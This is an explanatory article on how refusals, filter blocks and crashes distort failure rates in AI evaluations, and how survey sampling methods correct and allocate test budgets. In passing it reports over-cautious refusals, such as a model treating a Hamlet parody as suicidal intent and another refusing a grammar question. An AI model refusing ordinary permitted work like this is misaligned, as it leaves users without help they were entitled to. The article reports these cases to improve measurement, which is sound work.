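# Refusals and unscorable outputs in AI evaluations: allocating the test budget and correcting the failure rate

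## Test prompts without a score, and the failure rate they distort

An AI evaluation tests a language model or a system built around one. The evaluator sends the system a set of prompts and judges each output, for example as right or wrong, or as safe or failed. The main result is usually a proportion. In a capability test, it is the share of questions the model got right. In a safety test, it is the failure rate, the share of prompts on which the system did what the test counts as a failure.

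Some test prompts produce nothing that can be scored because the model declines to answer, a filter cuts off the reply, or the connection drops. Survey statisticians have the same problem when people hang up or don't answer the door, and they call it nonresponse. They have rules for deciding how many units to sample from each group and how to compute a rate from the answers they get. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to make the same two decisions, but whether the survey rules apply to AI tests depends a good deal on why the score is missing.

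### How a prompt ends without a verdict

An evaluation run is a program that takes each test item (a single question or problem), builds a prompt from it, sends the prompt to the company that hosts the model, stores the reply and passes it to a scorer. The scorer may be a few lines of code that compare the reply with a stored answer. When a stored answer won't do, the scorer is often a judge model, a second language model that grades the reply against written criteria. Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, also need a simulated computer for the agent to work in. Any of these parts can break. A prompt's output is scored if the evaluation reaches a verdict and unscored if it doesn't.

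The most familiar case is a refusal in words, where the model writes an ordinary reply declining the task. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, separates this from a block by a safety classifier, a filter that can stop a request or cut off a reply partway. Unlike a block, a refusal in words reaches the evaluator's program looking like any other answer, so someone has to find it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), suggests reading transcripts and searching for typical refusal phrases. At scale, it suggests using a second model to scan for refusals and having people check a sample of its findings.

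When a filter blocks a request, the reply carries a machine-readable label. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it typically has no content, a stop reason of "refusal" and the name of a policy area such as "cyber". Its status code indicates success, so an evaluator who only counts errors will miss it. Harmless work can also trigger the filter. Developers can have a blocked request sent automatically to a different Claude model. This is useful in a product, but in a test the resulting score belongs to that other model.

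Blocks by the provider's filter can far outnumber all other causes of missing responses. *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to predict how software, games and other simulated environments will respond to an action, covers 32,640 model-item pairs. Of these, 3,786 had no usable response, and 3,696 of those were blocked by the provider's filter, all on four Claude models. Nearly all the blocks cited restrictions on harmful cyber content. In 86 of the other 90 cases, the model used its entire output allowance of 65,536 tokens without producing a visible answer.

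Timeouts, transport errors and unreadable formats tend to be rarer. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, had 7,952 cells. Three stayed empty because the provider timed out, and one because the request exceeded the provider's rate limit. Six more held replies that the scoring program could not read. In two of these, the model gave an answer in the required data format and then a corrected one, but the program expected only one answer.

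Finally, the judge model may refuse to grade an answer from the evaluated model. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a safety study of a Brazilian Portuguese model, the judge refused to score two of six safety items regardless of the answer. The average for that category therefore used only four items, and the original report did not mention this.

The effect of an unscored output on the result depends partly on software settings that the evaluator may never have checked. *Scoring Policy*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains the settings of the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, using a run of four samples: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash and one unreadable grade from the judge. The accuracy is 1/2 because only two samples have a verdict. It could become 1/3 if the crash happened while the model was still working and the evaluator had turned on the option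 to score crashed runs. Inspect counts an unreadable answer from the evaluated model as wrong but excludes an unreadable grade from the judge.

Other defaults have a similar effect. Inspect doesn't treat a block by the provider's filter as an error unless the evaluator asks it to, as UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains, and the scorer grades whatever the model had produced before the block. Inspect also scores agent runs that hit a time or token limit, "nearly always as 'incorrect'", according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. That is sensible for a capability test, where an unfinished answer is useless. In a safety test, the same default can produce the opposite result, because a scorer that looks for a forbidden act will find none in an empty reply and may well record the run as safe.

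Resending the prompt produces a score in some of these cases, but *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain kinds of input, those inputs get more attempts than the rest, and so more chances to succeed.

### Blanks and refusals in the LALA benchmark

Most of these causes appear in one data set from October 2026. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) put 236 questions on linguistics and literature to 17 models, and human experts marked the 4,012 responses. Forty-one responses were blank, and all of them got a zero. Ministral 3 14B Base produced 22 of the blanks, GPT-OSS 120B seven, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemma 4 26B six each. The logs for Claude Fable 5 show three attempts at each failed question, none of which produced any text. For four of Gemma's blanks, the answer field was missing. Beyond that, the records do not fully explain the blanks.

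One question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten to sound like an AI chatbot and asks for an analysis of the change in style. GPT-5.6 Sol read the passage as a possible expression of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. Because this reply contains text, it counts as a bad answer rather than as one of the 41 blanks. The safety reaction may not have lowered the model's score much, since the human markers gave all 17 models zero on that question. But a reader can't tell from a zero whether the model misread the literature or never attempted the analysis.

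Written refusals were just as hard to classify. Another question misreads a metaphor in a folk song and builds on that misreading to ask for lewd anime recommendations. Three models declined without discussing the metaphor. A fourth declined to give recommendations but explained the metaphor, so its reply was both a refusal and an answer.

Blank responses made up 1% of this first run. When Foster and colleagues recomputed the scores using only questions for which every model had returned text, no model's score moved by more than 1.3 percentage points. In their second run, which used reworded questions and automated judges, 860 of 36,227 responses had no assessable text. Content filters caused all 47 of Claude Fable 5's blanks. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning accounted for 757, over a third of its responses. Its records for these held the numerical codes for tokens but no readable answer.

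The treatment of blanks determines whether that model scores above or below its sibling, Ministral 3 14B Instruct. With blanks counted as zeros, Reasoning scored 19.3% and Instruct 27.9%. With Reasoning's blanks left out, it scored 29.8% on the 199 questions where it gave at least one readable answer, and Instruct scored 28.3% on the same questions. The first pair of scores measures how useful the models were as the evaluators ran them. The second is closer to a measure of how well they analyse language, but it excludes the 23 questions where every attempt by Reasoning was unreadable.

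### When a refusal is the result

A refusal is sometimes what a test is meant to measure. If a prompt asks for help with a weapon, the evaluator should score a refusal as safe. But in LALA, Llama 3.1 8B refused a question about the grammatical attachment of the phrase "in sexless marriages". That refusal gives no information about the model's grasp of grammar, even if its wording is identical to a refusal of the weapon prompt.

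How a benchmark treats refusals depends on its purpose. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals and unreadable replies as incorrect so that a model cannot raise its score by skipping hard questions. *GYROval* (2026) measures cultural values by having models choose between two options, and it excludes refusals because a model that picks neither option has not revealed a preference.

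Agent tests add a case that fits neither rule. Suppose a test checks whether an agent will delete a customer's records without permission, and the chance to do so comes at the twentieth step. If a filter stops the run at the third step, the agent never reaches the decision, so it has behaved neither well nor badly. Counting the run as safe would credit the agent with restraint it had no chance to show. The evaluator should label the run "unscored" and estimate the failure rate from the runs that reached the decision.

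### Strata, response rates and what "missing at random" means

Unscored outputs distort the failure rate mainly when they are concentrated in certain parts of the test, as they often are. In *GlobeBench*, the filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 374 of 526 items about code (71%) and on 11 of 334 items about games (3%). *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), a study of how agents report faulty tools, left out 84 of 480 runs because of step limits and invalid tool calls. Of these, 37 came from a single test condition, in which the tool returned an error code that the agents did not recognise and the Llama models tended to keep retrying.

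To deal with this, survey statisticians divide the population into strata, which are groups that do not overlap and together cover the whole population. Strata might be age bands in a survey, or topics or types of hazard in a set of test prompts. Each stratum h has a weight W_h, its share of the population the result should describe, which may be the full set of prompts or the system's real use. The weights add up to 1. Each stratum also has a response rate φ_h, the share of prompts tested in it that yield a scored output.

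Szeitl and Rudas (2020), in *Reducing Variance with Sample Allocation Based on Expected Response Rates*, sort the people in a stratum into four cells for a yes-or-no survey question: answered yes, answered no, did not answer but would have said yes, and did not answer but would have said no. The survey gives the first two counts but only the sum of the last two. In a safety test, "failed" corresponds to yes and "safe" to no.

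The effect on the failure rate depends on how the unscored outputs would have split between passes and failures. If they would have split in the same proportion as the scored outputs within each stratum, they are missing at random, meaning that within a stratum, whether an output gets a score is unrelated to what the score would have been. Szeitl and Rudas assume this throughout. The response rate and the failure rate may still differ between strata. If the unscored outputs would have split differently from the scored ones even within a stratum, they are missing not at random.

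An evaluator cannot tell from the data alone which of the two holds, because the evidence would be in the missing outputs, but can look at how those outputs went missing. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's surroundings influence its behaviour, lost about 6% of its samples. More than 95% of the recorded error messages came from outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch the model's API key, and the errors came in bursts during which every new run failed. Most of those runs had probably ended before the model produced any output. A failure that early can hardly depend on what the output would have been, so this is about as good a case for missing at random as an evaluator is likely to get.

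The case is much weaker for a filter that stops the model's reply partway through when the content breaks a rule. If the test counts harmful text as a failure, such a filter is most likely to remove the replies that would have counted as failures.

Similar response rates across test conditions are only partly reassuring, because they don't show what the missing replies would have contained. *AMEL* (2026), which studies whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's judgments, found that 22.3% of the replies from Claude Opus 4.6 were unreadable, at much the same rate in every condition. The paper describes these replies as roughly missing at random, but it also fills them in with the most damaging and then the most favourable answers.

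When outputs are missing at random within strata, the correction is simple. Compute the failure rate among the scored outputs of each stratum, then average those rates with the stratum weights:

post-stratified estimate = Σ_h W_h × (failures in stratum h ÷ scored outputs in stratum h)

"Post-stratified" means that the weights are applied after the data are collected. The usual alternative is complete-case analysis, which drops the unscored outputs and divides total failures by total scored outputs across all strata. The post-stratified estimate needs at least one scored output in every stratum, because a stratum where a filter blocks every output has no observed failure rate to weight.

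### An invented example with 3,000 agent runs

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator has a budget of 3,000 test runs and wants to estimate the rate at which an agent takes a forbidden action when it has the opportunity. The tasks fall into three strata: routine office work (weight 0.70), work on customer accounts (0.20) and work on network security (0.10). In that order, the true failure rates are 1%, 5% and 20%, and the response rates are 98%, 80% and 40%. The response rate is lowest for security tasks because they often trigger the provider's filter. Every unscored run ended before the agent reached the tested decision.

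The example also assumes that, within a stratum, the runs that ended early would have failed as often as the others. Their ending early makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because an agent heading toward a forbidden action may already be doing things at step three that trigger a filter.

The evaluator uses proportional allocation, which sends each stratum a share of the runs equal to its weight. On average, the result looks like this:

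| Stratum | Weight | Runs sent | Response rate | Scored outputs | Failure rate | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (office work) | 0.70 | 2,100 | 98% | 2,058 | 1% | 20.6 |
| 2 (customer accounts) | 0.20 | 600 | 80% | 480 | 5% | 24.0 |
| 3 (network security) | 0.10 | 300 | 40% | 120 | 20% | 24.0 |
| All | 1.00 | 3,000 | 88.6% | 2,658 | | 68.6 |

Complete-case analysis divides 68.6 failures by 2,658 scored outputs and gives 2.58%. The post-stratified estimate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.70%, which is the true rate. The complete-case estimate therefore understates the true rate by about 30%. If the software had marked the 342 unscored runs as safe, the reported rate would have been even lower, at 68.6 / 3,000 = 2.29%.

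Nearly all of the gap comes from the third stratum, security tasks. They make up 10% of the runs but only 4.5% of the scored outputs, because 180 of the 300 security runs never reached the decision. As a result, they contribute 0.90 percentage points to the pooled rate, compared with 2.00 to the true rate. The second stratum's contribution is 0.10 points too low for the same reason, and the first stratum's is 0.07 points too high because office work makes up 77% of the scored outputs but only 70% of the tasks. Post-stratification corrects the shift by weighting each scored security run by about 2.2 and each scored office run by about 0.9.

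In general, the complete-case rate differs from the true rate by the weighted covariance between response rates and failure rates across strata, divided by the overall response rate. Here that is −0.0099 ÷ 0.886, or −1.12 percentage points. The covariance is zero, and pooling adds no bias, if all strata have the same response rate or the same failure rate. It is negative when the riskiest prompts go unanswered most often, which tends to happen when a filter targets risky topics. If the office tasks had kept crashing instead, the pooled rate would have been too high.

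A bigger test budget would not correct this error. With 30,000 runs, the evaluator would still get 2.58% on average, with a narrower margin of error. The overall response rate of 88.6% gives little warning of the problem, because it mostly reflects the response rate on office work.

The correction assumes that unscored runs in a stratum would have failed at the same rate as scored ones, and it is only as accurate as that assumption. If the 180 unscored security runs would have failed 35% of the time instead of 20%, the failure rate for the whole stratum would be 29% and the true overall rate 4.6%. The evaluator would see the same table and still report 3.70%.

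The evaluator can fix the second weakness, unlike the first. The security stratum contributes more than half of the 3.70%, but its own rate is based on only 120 scored outputs, 24 of them failures. Office work contributes less than a fifth and has 2,058 scored outputs. An evaluator who expected a 40% response rate in the security stratum could have allocated it more than 300 runs at the start.

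## A rule that sends more prompts where fewer are answered

An evaluator who wants 300 scored outputs on security tasks and expects a 40% response rate can divide 300 by 0.4 and send 750 runs. This is inverse-response allocation, and survey designers use it often. The European Social Survey's *ESS6 sampling guidelines* (2023) advise drawing larger samples in big cities if past surveys show that fewer people respond there. *Optimal Stratified Sampling for Probability-Based Online Panels* (Eggleston, 2025) describes a US Census Bureau panel that sampled addresses likely to house Hispanic or non-White people at twice the rate of other addresses. The bureau chose that figure by a rule of thumb based on past response rates. In the panel itself, 19.0% of White non-Hispanic addresses answered the recruitment survey, and 59.7% of those recruits answered later surveys. For Hispanic addresses, the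 rates were 13.5% and 45.6%. Dividing by the product of each group's two rates would have meant sampling Hispanic addresses at 1.8 times the rate of White non-Hispanic ones, close to the doubled rate the bureau used.

In a 2020 preprint, published in a journal in 2022, Szeitl and Rudas asked whether the rule gives a more precise final estimate than proportional allocation. Both designs end with post-stratification, so under the paper's assumptions both give the right answer on average. They differ in variance, which is how much the estimate would change if the evaluator repeated the whole test with freshly drawn prompts.

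### The two formulas and their variances

Let m be the number of scored outputs the evaluator wants, r_h the expected response rate in stratum h, and r = Σ_h W_h r_h the expected response rate overall. The number of prompts to send in stratum h is then

proportional allocation: n_h = W_h × m ÷ r

inverse-response allocation: n_h = W_h × m ÷ r_h

The two designs send m ÷ r and m × Σ_h (W_h ÷ r_h) prompts in total. If the expected rates are correct, both produce m scored outputs on average. With inverse-response allocation, each stratum also supplies its correct share W_h of those outputs on average, so even the complete-case rate is correct on average.

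The variance comparison starts with a single stratum that gets n prompts and has true response rate φ and failure rate q. If the test produces X failures and Y safe outputs, the estimated failure rate is X ÷ (X + Y). Both counts vary by chance, so Szeitl and Rudas use the delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation around the expected counts. The approximation works well when the counts are large.

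1. The expected counts are nφq for X and nφ(1−q) for Y.
2. One extra failure changes the estimate by Y ÷ (X+Y)², which is (1−q) ÷ (nφ) at the expected counts. One extra safe output changes it by −X ÷ (X+Y)², or −q ÷ (nφ).
3. The variance of X is nφq(1−φq), the variance of Y is nφ(1−q)(1−φ(1−q)), and their covariance is −nφ²q(1−q).
4. The variance of the estimate is the variance of X times the square of its slope from step 2, plus the same for Y, plus twice the covariance times both slopes. The terms containing φ² in the numerator cancel, leaving nφq(1−q) ÷ (nφ)².

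variance of the stratum rate = q(1−q) ÷ (nφ)

Since nφ is the expected number of scored outputs, this is the usual variance of a proportion, with scored outputs in place of prompts. In the invented example above, 300 security runs with a 40% response rate and a 20% failure rate give a variance of 0.16 ÷ 120 = 0.00133, so the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. *Optimizing Stratified Sampling Allocations to Account for Heteroscedasticity and Nonresponse* (Mendelson, 2023) adds a correction for chance variation in the number of scored outputs. The correction is about half a percent here, but it reaches about 10% when a stratum with a low response rate yields only ten scored outputs.

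The post-stratified estimate adds up the stratum rates with weights W_h, so its variance adds up the stratum variances with weights W_h². Inserting the two formulas for n_h gives

proportional allocation: V = (1/m) × Σ_h W_h q_h(1−q_h) × r ÷ φ_h

inverse-response allocation: V = (1/m) × Σ_h W_h q_h(1−q_h) × r_h ÷ φ_h

Szeitl and Rudas's theorem states that if the expected response rates are correct, inverse-response allocation never has the larger variance. Suppose that the score variance, q_h(1−q_h), is the same in every stratum. It then cancels out of the comparison, and the claim becomes

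1 ÷ Σ_h (W_h ÷ φ_h) ≤ Σ_h W_h φ_h

The left side is the weighted harmonic mean of the response rates, and the right side is their weighted arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean is never larger, and the two means are equal only if all the response rates are equal. For two equal strata with response rates of 90% and 30%, the harmonic mean is 45% and the arithmetic mean is 60%.

The theorem as stated also covers strata with different score variances, but it is wrong for them. The inequality requires the same weights on both sides, and unequal score variances change the weights on only one. Suppose the same two strata have failure rates of 50% where 90% of prompts get a score and 1% where 30% do, and the target is 600 scored outputs. Proportional allocation yields 450 from the first stratum and 150 from the second, while inverse-response allocation yields 300 from each. Inverse-response allocation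 sends a third more prompts, yet its variance is 39% higher, because it moves scored outputs from the stratum where the failure rate is hard to estimate to one where nearly every output is safe.

### What happens when the expected response rates are wrong

An evaluator rarely knows the response rates in advance, so Szeitl and Rudas also computed both variances for cases where the expected rates are off. They used three strata with 20%, 30% and 50% of the population and a target of 1,000 answers. Each stratum's true response rate could be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and so could its expected rate, which makes 15,625 combinations. With different values for the proportion being estimated, the total came to 15,625,000. (The paper describes those values as running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, but the total fits only ten values per stratum.)

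The paper measures the error by adding up the gaps between expected and true response rates across the three strata. *Surveying the human population* (Szeitl, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the journal version of the paper, reports that inverse-response allocation almost always had the lower variance when this sum was below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the two designs did about equally well. The rates in the simulation are 0.2 apart, so a sum below 0.3 means that all three expected rates were correct or that one was a single step off. Only 725 of the 15,625 combinations, fewer than 5%, meet this condition.

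The two versions of the paper differ on what happens with larger errors. According to the preprint, the rule still wins if the true response rates differ widely from one another, or if they are closer to the expected rates than to their own average. The journal version finds no systematic effect of how widely the true rates differ, and concludes that the rule always wins when the expected rates are spread about as widely as the true ones, even if they are wrong for individual strata.

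The paper's own formulas contradict that last condition. Suppose the true response rates in three strata are 90%, 90% and 10%, and the evaluator expects 10%, 10% and 90%. The expected rates have the same spread as the true ones, but in the reverse order. Inverse-response allocation then sends 5,556 prompts, 5,000 of them to the two strata with 90% response rates. The third stratum, which is half of the population, yields only 56 scored outputs. Proportional allocation sends 2,000 prompts and gets 100 scored outputs from that stratum. If score variances are equal across strata, proportional allocation gives an estimate with 39% lower variance while using little more than a third as many prompts.

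Szeitl gives a formula that explains this. Subtracting one variance from the other leaves

V(inverse-response) − V(proportional) = (1/m) × Σ_h W_h q_h(1−q_h) × (r_h − r) ÷ φ_h

A stratum with a below-average expected response rate contributes a negative term, which favours inverse-response allocation, and a low true response rate makes that term more negative. The rule therefore gains most when the evaluator correctly identifies the strata with low response rates and those strata also have large weights and high score variances.

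### The same comparison with an equal number of prompts

The theorem compares two designs that aim for the same number of answers, but they don't send the same number of prompts. The difference can be large. Take two equal strata with equal score variance, response rates of 90% and 30%, and a target of 600 scored outputs:

| Design | Prompts sent (90% stratum + 30% stratum) | Scored outputs | Relative variance |
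|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 450 + 150 = 600 | 1.33 |
| Inverse-response, same number of answers | 333 + 1,000 = 1,333 | 300 + 300 = 600 | 1.00 |
| Inverse-response, same number of prompts | 250 + 750 = 1,000 | 225 + 225 = 450 | 1.33 |

Inverse-response allocation reduces the variance by a factor of 1.33, but only by sending 1.33 times as many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, it has no advantage. When score variances are equal, the two factors always cancel, because the ratio of the variances and the ratio of the prompt totals both equal r × Σ_h (W_h ÷ φ_h).

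Mendelson points out that Szeitl and Rudas "did not consider costs" and proves a more general version of this result. For a fixed number of people invited to a survey, dividing a Neyman allocation by the response rates leaves the variance unchanged. Neyman allocation gives each stratum a share proportional to W_h times the standard deviation of its scores, √(q_h(1−q_h)). When the standard deviations are equal, Neyman and proportional allocation are the same.

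Proportional allocation gets more answers in total, but too many of them come from the stratum with the higher response rate. Inverse-response allocation gets equal numbers of answers from the two strata, but it sends three quarters of the prompts to the stratum where 70% go unanswered. An intermediate split, with 366 prompts for the higher-response stratum and 634 for the other, would lower the variance by about 7% compared with either design. This is the square-root allocation, which the next section derives.

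Whether it is fairer to compare allocations at equal numbers of prompts or equal numbers of answers depends on what the evaluator pays for. If human experts grade every answer and running the model costs almost nothing, a blocked prompt is nearly free, and inverse-response allocation gives a real gain. If the main expense is running an agent for hours, a run that a filter stops near the end costs about as much as one that yields a verdict.

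Wrong expectations also have a different effect when the number of prompts is fixed. Suppose the evaluator in the example has 1,000 prompts and correctly expects a 90% response rate in one stratum, but expects 10% in the other, where the true rate is 30%. The rule then sends 100 prompts to the first stratum and 900 to the second, and the variance is 67% higher than under proportional allocation. If the evaluator instead expects 50% in the second stratum, the split is 357 and 643, and the variance is 7% lower than under proportional allocation. An evaluator who is unsure of a stratum's response rate but still wants to use this rule should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

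### When the hard-to-score prompts also have the most variable scores

When score variances differ between strata, inverse-response allocation can do better or worse than proportional allocation with the same number of prompts. It does better if the covariance between q_h(1−q_h) and 1 ÷ φ_h, weighted by W_h, is positive, meaning that strata with low response rates tend to have high score variances. In the earlier counterexample, the failure rate is 50% in the stratum with the higher response rate and 1% in the other, so the covariance is negative and inverse-response allocation has an 86% higher variance than proportional allocation. If the two failure rates are swapped, its variance is 32% lower.

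Safety tests may often fall on the favourable side, because the riskiest prompts tend to go unanswered most often and, as long as failure rates stay below 50%, a higher rate means a higher score variance. The invented agent test has this pattern. These are the results of four ways to divide its 3,000 runs:

| Allocation | Runs sent (office / accounts / security) | Scored outputs | Standard error |
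|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,100 / 600 / 300 | 2,058 / 480 / 120 | 0.44 points |
| Proportional, divided by response rates | 1,764 / 618 / 618 | 1,729 / 494 / 247 | 0.36 points |
| Neyman | 1,364 / 853 / 783 | 1,336 / 683 / 313 | 0.34 points |
| Neyman, divided by response rates | 945 / 725 / 1,330 | 926 / 580 / 532 | 0.34 points |

Dividing the proportional allocation by the response rates lowers the variance by a third, because it happens to move runs to the stratum with the most variable scores. Neyman allocation is designed to move runs there, and it lowers the variance slightly more without using the response rates. Dividing the Neyman allocation by the response rates leaves the precision unchanged, as Mendelson's result implies, and yields nearly 300 fewer scored outputs.

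Neyman allocation needs the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the standard deviations with a smaller, cheaper model that answers every question ten times. They sort the questions into five strata by how much the ten answers differ in meaning, and use the average agreement within each stratum as a stand-in for accuracy. On four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and image understanding, this method saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget compared with picking questions at random.

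The allocation formula that Liu and colleagues use has no term for response rates. If it were an exact Neyman allocation, Mendelson's result implies that leaving them out would be no worse than dividing by them. But the formula is deliberately closer to proportional allocation. It adds 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation, which can be at most 0.5, so a question in one stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be selected as a question in another. With an allocation this close to proportional, adjusting for response rates could still help if the questions that go unanswered also have the most variable scores.

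### The assumption about the missing answers

All of these variances assume that outputs are missing at random within strata, meaning that response is independent of the answer within each stratum. Szeitl and Rudas call this "missing completely at random", but as Szeitl's thesis defines it, that stronger term requires the same response rate throughout the population.

Mendelson makes the same assumption and notes that without it, it is unclear how to draw valid conclusions from the data, let alone allocate the sample. In the invented test, raising security runs from 300 to 618 shrinks the standard error of that stratum's observed rate from 3.7 to 2.5 percentage points. If the blocked runs would have failed more often than the scored ones, the observed rate is too low, and the extra runs would only make the evaluator more confident in it.

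## The 2016 US military voting survey and the optimal allocation

In the two-stratum example with response rates of 90% and 30%, the best split of 1,000 prompts was 366 and 634, which neither common rule gives. The method for calculating that split comes from the third paper in Mendelson's dissertation, which adds response rates and costs to a formula from 1934. Mendelson and Michael Elliott published a journal version in 2024.

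### Neyman's formula

The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *Aspects of the Representative Method*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of sampled units among strata when every unit gives an answer. Write S_h for the standard deviation of the scores in stratum h and n for the total number of prompts. If the strata are large, the variance of the weighted average is Σ_h W_h²S_h² ÷ n_h. Neyman's step was to split this into a part that the allocation cannot change and a part that it can:

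V = A² ÷ n + Σ_h n_h × (W_h S_h ÷ n_h − A ÷ n)², where A = Σ_h W_h S_h

The second part is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero under Neyman allocation, where n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. Under proportional allocation, it equals the weighted variance of the S_h around their average A, divided by n. Neyman allocation therefore lowers the variance most, relative to proportional allocation, when the standard deviations differ widely. A stratum with a 20% failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.40, and one with a 1% failure rate has 0.10, so Neyman allocation gives the first four times as many prompts relative to its size.

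The Russian statistician Tchuprow derived the same allocation in 1923, but other statisticians only discovered his paper after Neyman's came out, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field.

Neyman's own application was a survey of the Polish working class by the Institute for Social Problems in Warsaw. The sampled units were census districts of roughly 30 to 500 people. Workers might make up 60% of the population in some strata and 5% in others. The counts the institute wanted, such as married workers or workers with a given number of children, rose and fell with the number of workers in a district, so one set of adjustments could serve all of them. Neyman didn't think it was always wise to drop the 5% strata, because they might contain as many workers in total as the others, and those workers might have quite different families.

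Neyman also warned that "a wrong adjustment" can give a larger variance than proportional sampling. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has the failure rates backwards and expects 20% on office work and 1% on network security. Neyman allocation then gives office work about 2,520 of the 3,000 runs and security about 90. The standard error of the overall failure rate is 0.73 percentage points, compared with 0.44 under proportional allocation. Neyman recommended proportional allocation for surveys with many unrelated questions, or with questions not yet chosen.

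### What an unanswered invitation costs

Early sampling theory barely covered nonresponse. Mendelson found that current textbooks still mostly treat nonresponse and allocation in separate chapters. One has a worked example that inflates each stratum's sample to make up for expected losses, but it gives no theory for doing so. Part of the problem is that "sample size" can mean the number of people invited or the number who answer. Applying Neyman's formula to invitations ignores response rates, while applying it to answers requires dividing by each stratum's response rate to get the number of invitations. When the strata have equal standard deviations, the first method gives proportional allocation and the second gives the inverse-response allocation that Szeitl and Rudas studied.

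Mendelson's way of choosing between them is to put a price on nonresponse. Let c_R be the cost of a person who answers and c_NR the cost of one who doesn't, and let τ be the ratio c_R ÷ c_NR. The average cost of an invitation in stratum h is then

c_h = φ_h × c_R + (1 − φ_h) × c_NR = c_NR × (1 + φ_h(τ − 1))

In a web survey with mailed invitations and no payment for answering, the money goes on printing, postage and any gift sent with the letter. Respondents and nonrespondents therefore cost about the same, so τ is close to 1. A paper survey that pays people after they respond, scans their forms and has staff code the written answers might have a τ of 2 or 3. Fixed costs don't affect the allocation.

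The derivation takes four steps:

1. With nonresponse, stratum h yields about n_h φ_h answers, so the variance is V = Σ_h W_h²S_h² ÷ (n_h φ_h). The expected cost is C = Σ_h n_h c_h.
2. Doubling every n_h halves V and doubles C, so the product V × C depends only on how the sample is divided. The division with the smallest product gives the lowest variance for any budget and the lowest cost for any variance.
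3. Let a_h = W_h S_h ÷ √(n_h φ_h) and b_h = √(n_h c_h). Then V × C = (Σ_h a_h²)(Σ_h b_h²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least (Σ_h a_h b_h)², which equals (Σ_h W_h S_h √(c_h ÷ φ_h))². The n_h have cancelled, so no allocation can go below this value.
4. The product reaches that minimum only if a_h ÷ b_h is the same in every stratum, which requires

n_h proportional to W_h S_h ÷ √(φ_h c_h)

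Since W_h is the stratum's share of the population, the stratum's size N_h can replace it. If everyone answers, the formula reduces to the textbook rule for strata with different costs. If the costs are also equal, it reduces to Neyman's allocation. If only the cost per invitation is equal, c_h drops out and leaves the square-root allocation, W_h S_h ÷ √φ_h, which also applies when the limit is on the number of invitations rather than on money.

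Stratum h should supply answers in proportion to W_h S_h ÷ √(c_h ÷ φ_h), where c_h ÷ φ_h is the expected cost of one answer. If an answer costs four times as much in one stratum as in another, the more expensive stratum should supply half as many answers for its size and variability. Dividing the number of people sampled by the full response rate, instead of its square root, ignores the higher cost of an answer where fewer people respond. Leaving the response rate out makes the number of answers fall in proportion to the response rate.

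### The correction for a random number of answers

Step 1 treats the number of answers as fixed at n_h φ_h, but it varies by chance, and the variance depends on the reciprocal of that number. Suppose a stratum is equally likely to produce 5 or 15 answers. The average is 10, but the average of 1/5 and 1/15 is 0.133, a third more than 1/10, because getting 5 fewer answers than average raises the reciprocal more than getting 5 extra lowers it.

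Mendelson accounts for this with a factor ζ_h, the expected number of answers times the expected value of its reciprocal. ζ_h multiplies the stratum's variance, and its square root multiplies the stratum's share of the sample. The reciprocal is undefined if nobody answers, so the calculation uses a binomial distribution that excludes zero. Because ζ_h depends on n_h, the designer starts with ζ_h = 1, computes the allocation, updates ζ_h and repeats until the values converge.

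In the application below, this moves few invitations between strata. The largest stratum loses 42 of its 8,309. A stratum of young Army officers overseas, with only about four expected answers, gets 26 invitations instead of 23. With 50,000 invitations, the chance variation adds between 1.6% and 3.0% to the variance, depending on the allocation. The increase is largest under inverse-response allocation, which leaves some high-response strata with very few invitations.

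### 50,000 invitations

The Federal Voting Assistance Program, an agency of the US Department of Defense, helps military personnel and citizens abroad to vote. As its *U.S. Military Voter Experiences During the 2016 General Election* describes, the agency reports to Congress on their registration and turnout after general elections. One source for these reports is a survey of active-duty personnel. In 2016, the agency sampled 90,982 people from personnel records and asked them to complete a web questionnaire, sending each person up to four letters and eight emails.

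Mendelson used the 77,333 people in the control group of an experiment on response rates, minus 1,785 who had left active duty before the survey began. They represent 1.28 million personnel. The agency had built 212 strata from branch of service, pay grade, age, sex and location. Mendelson formed 91 strata from the slightly coarser grouping in the public data and estimated a response rate for each.

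About 14% responded overall. Response rates in most strata ranged from 1.9% for US-based Army men aged 18 to 24 in the lower enlisted grades to 43% for US-based male Air Force officers in grades O4 to O6. A few small strata had higher rates, up to 61% for Coast Guard warrant officers.

Mendelson then asked how best to distribute 50,000 invitations, assuming that every invitation costs the same and that the standard deviation is the same in every stratum. The second assumption is common for surveys with many questions.

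| Allocation | Response rate | Respondents | Design effect | Effective respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 13.6% | 6,794 | 2.37 | 2,865 |
| Inverse-response | 5.7% | 2,865 | 1.00 | 2,865 |
| Square-root | 9.0% | 4,494 | 1.26 | 3,570 |

The design effect is the factor by which unequal weights inflate the variance. The effective number of respondents is the actual number divided by the design effect, which is the size of an equally weighted sample with the same precision. The square-root allocation has 25% more effective respondents than either common rule, so it would match their precision with about 40,100 invitations.

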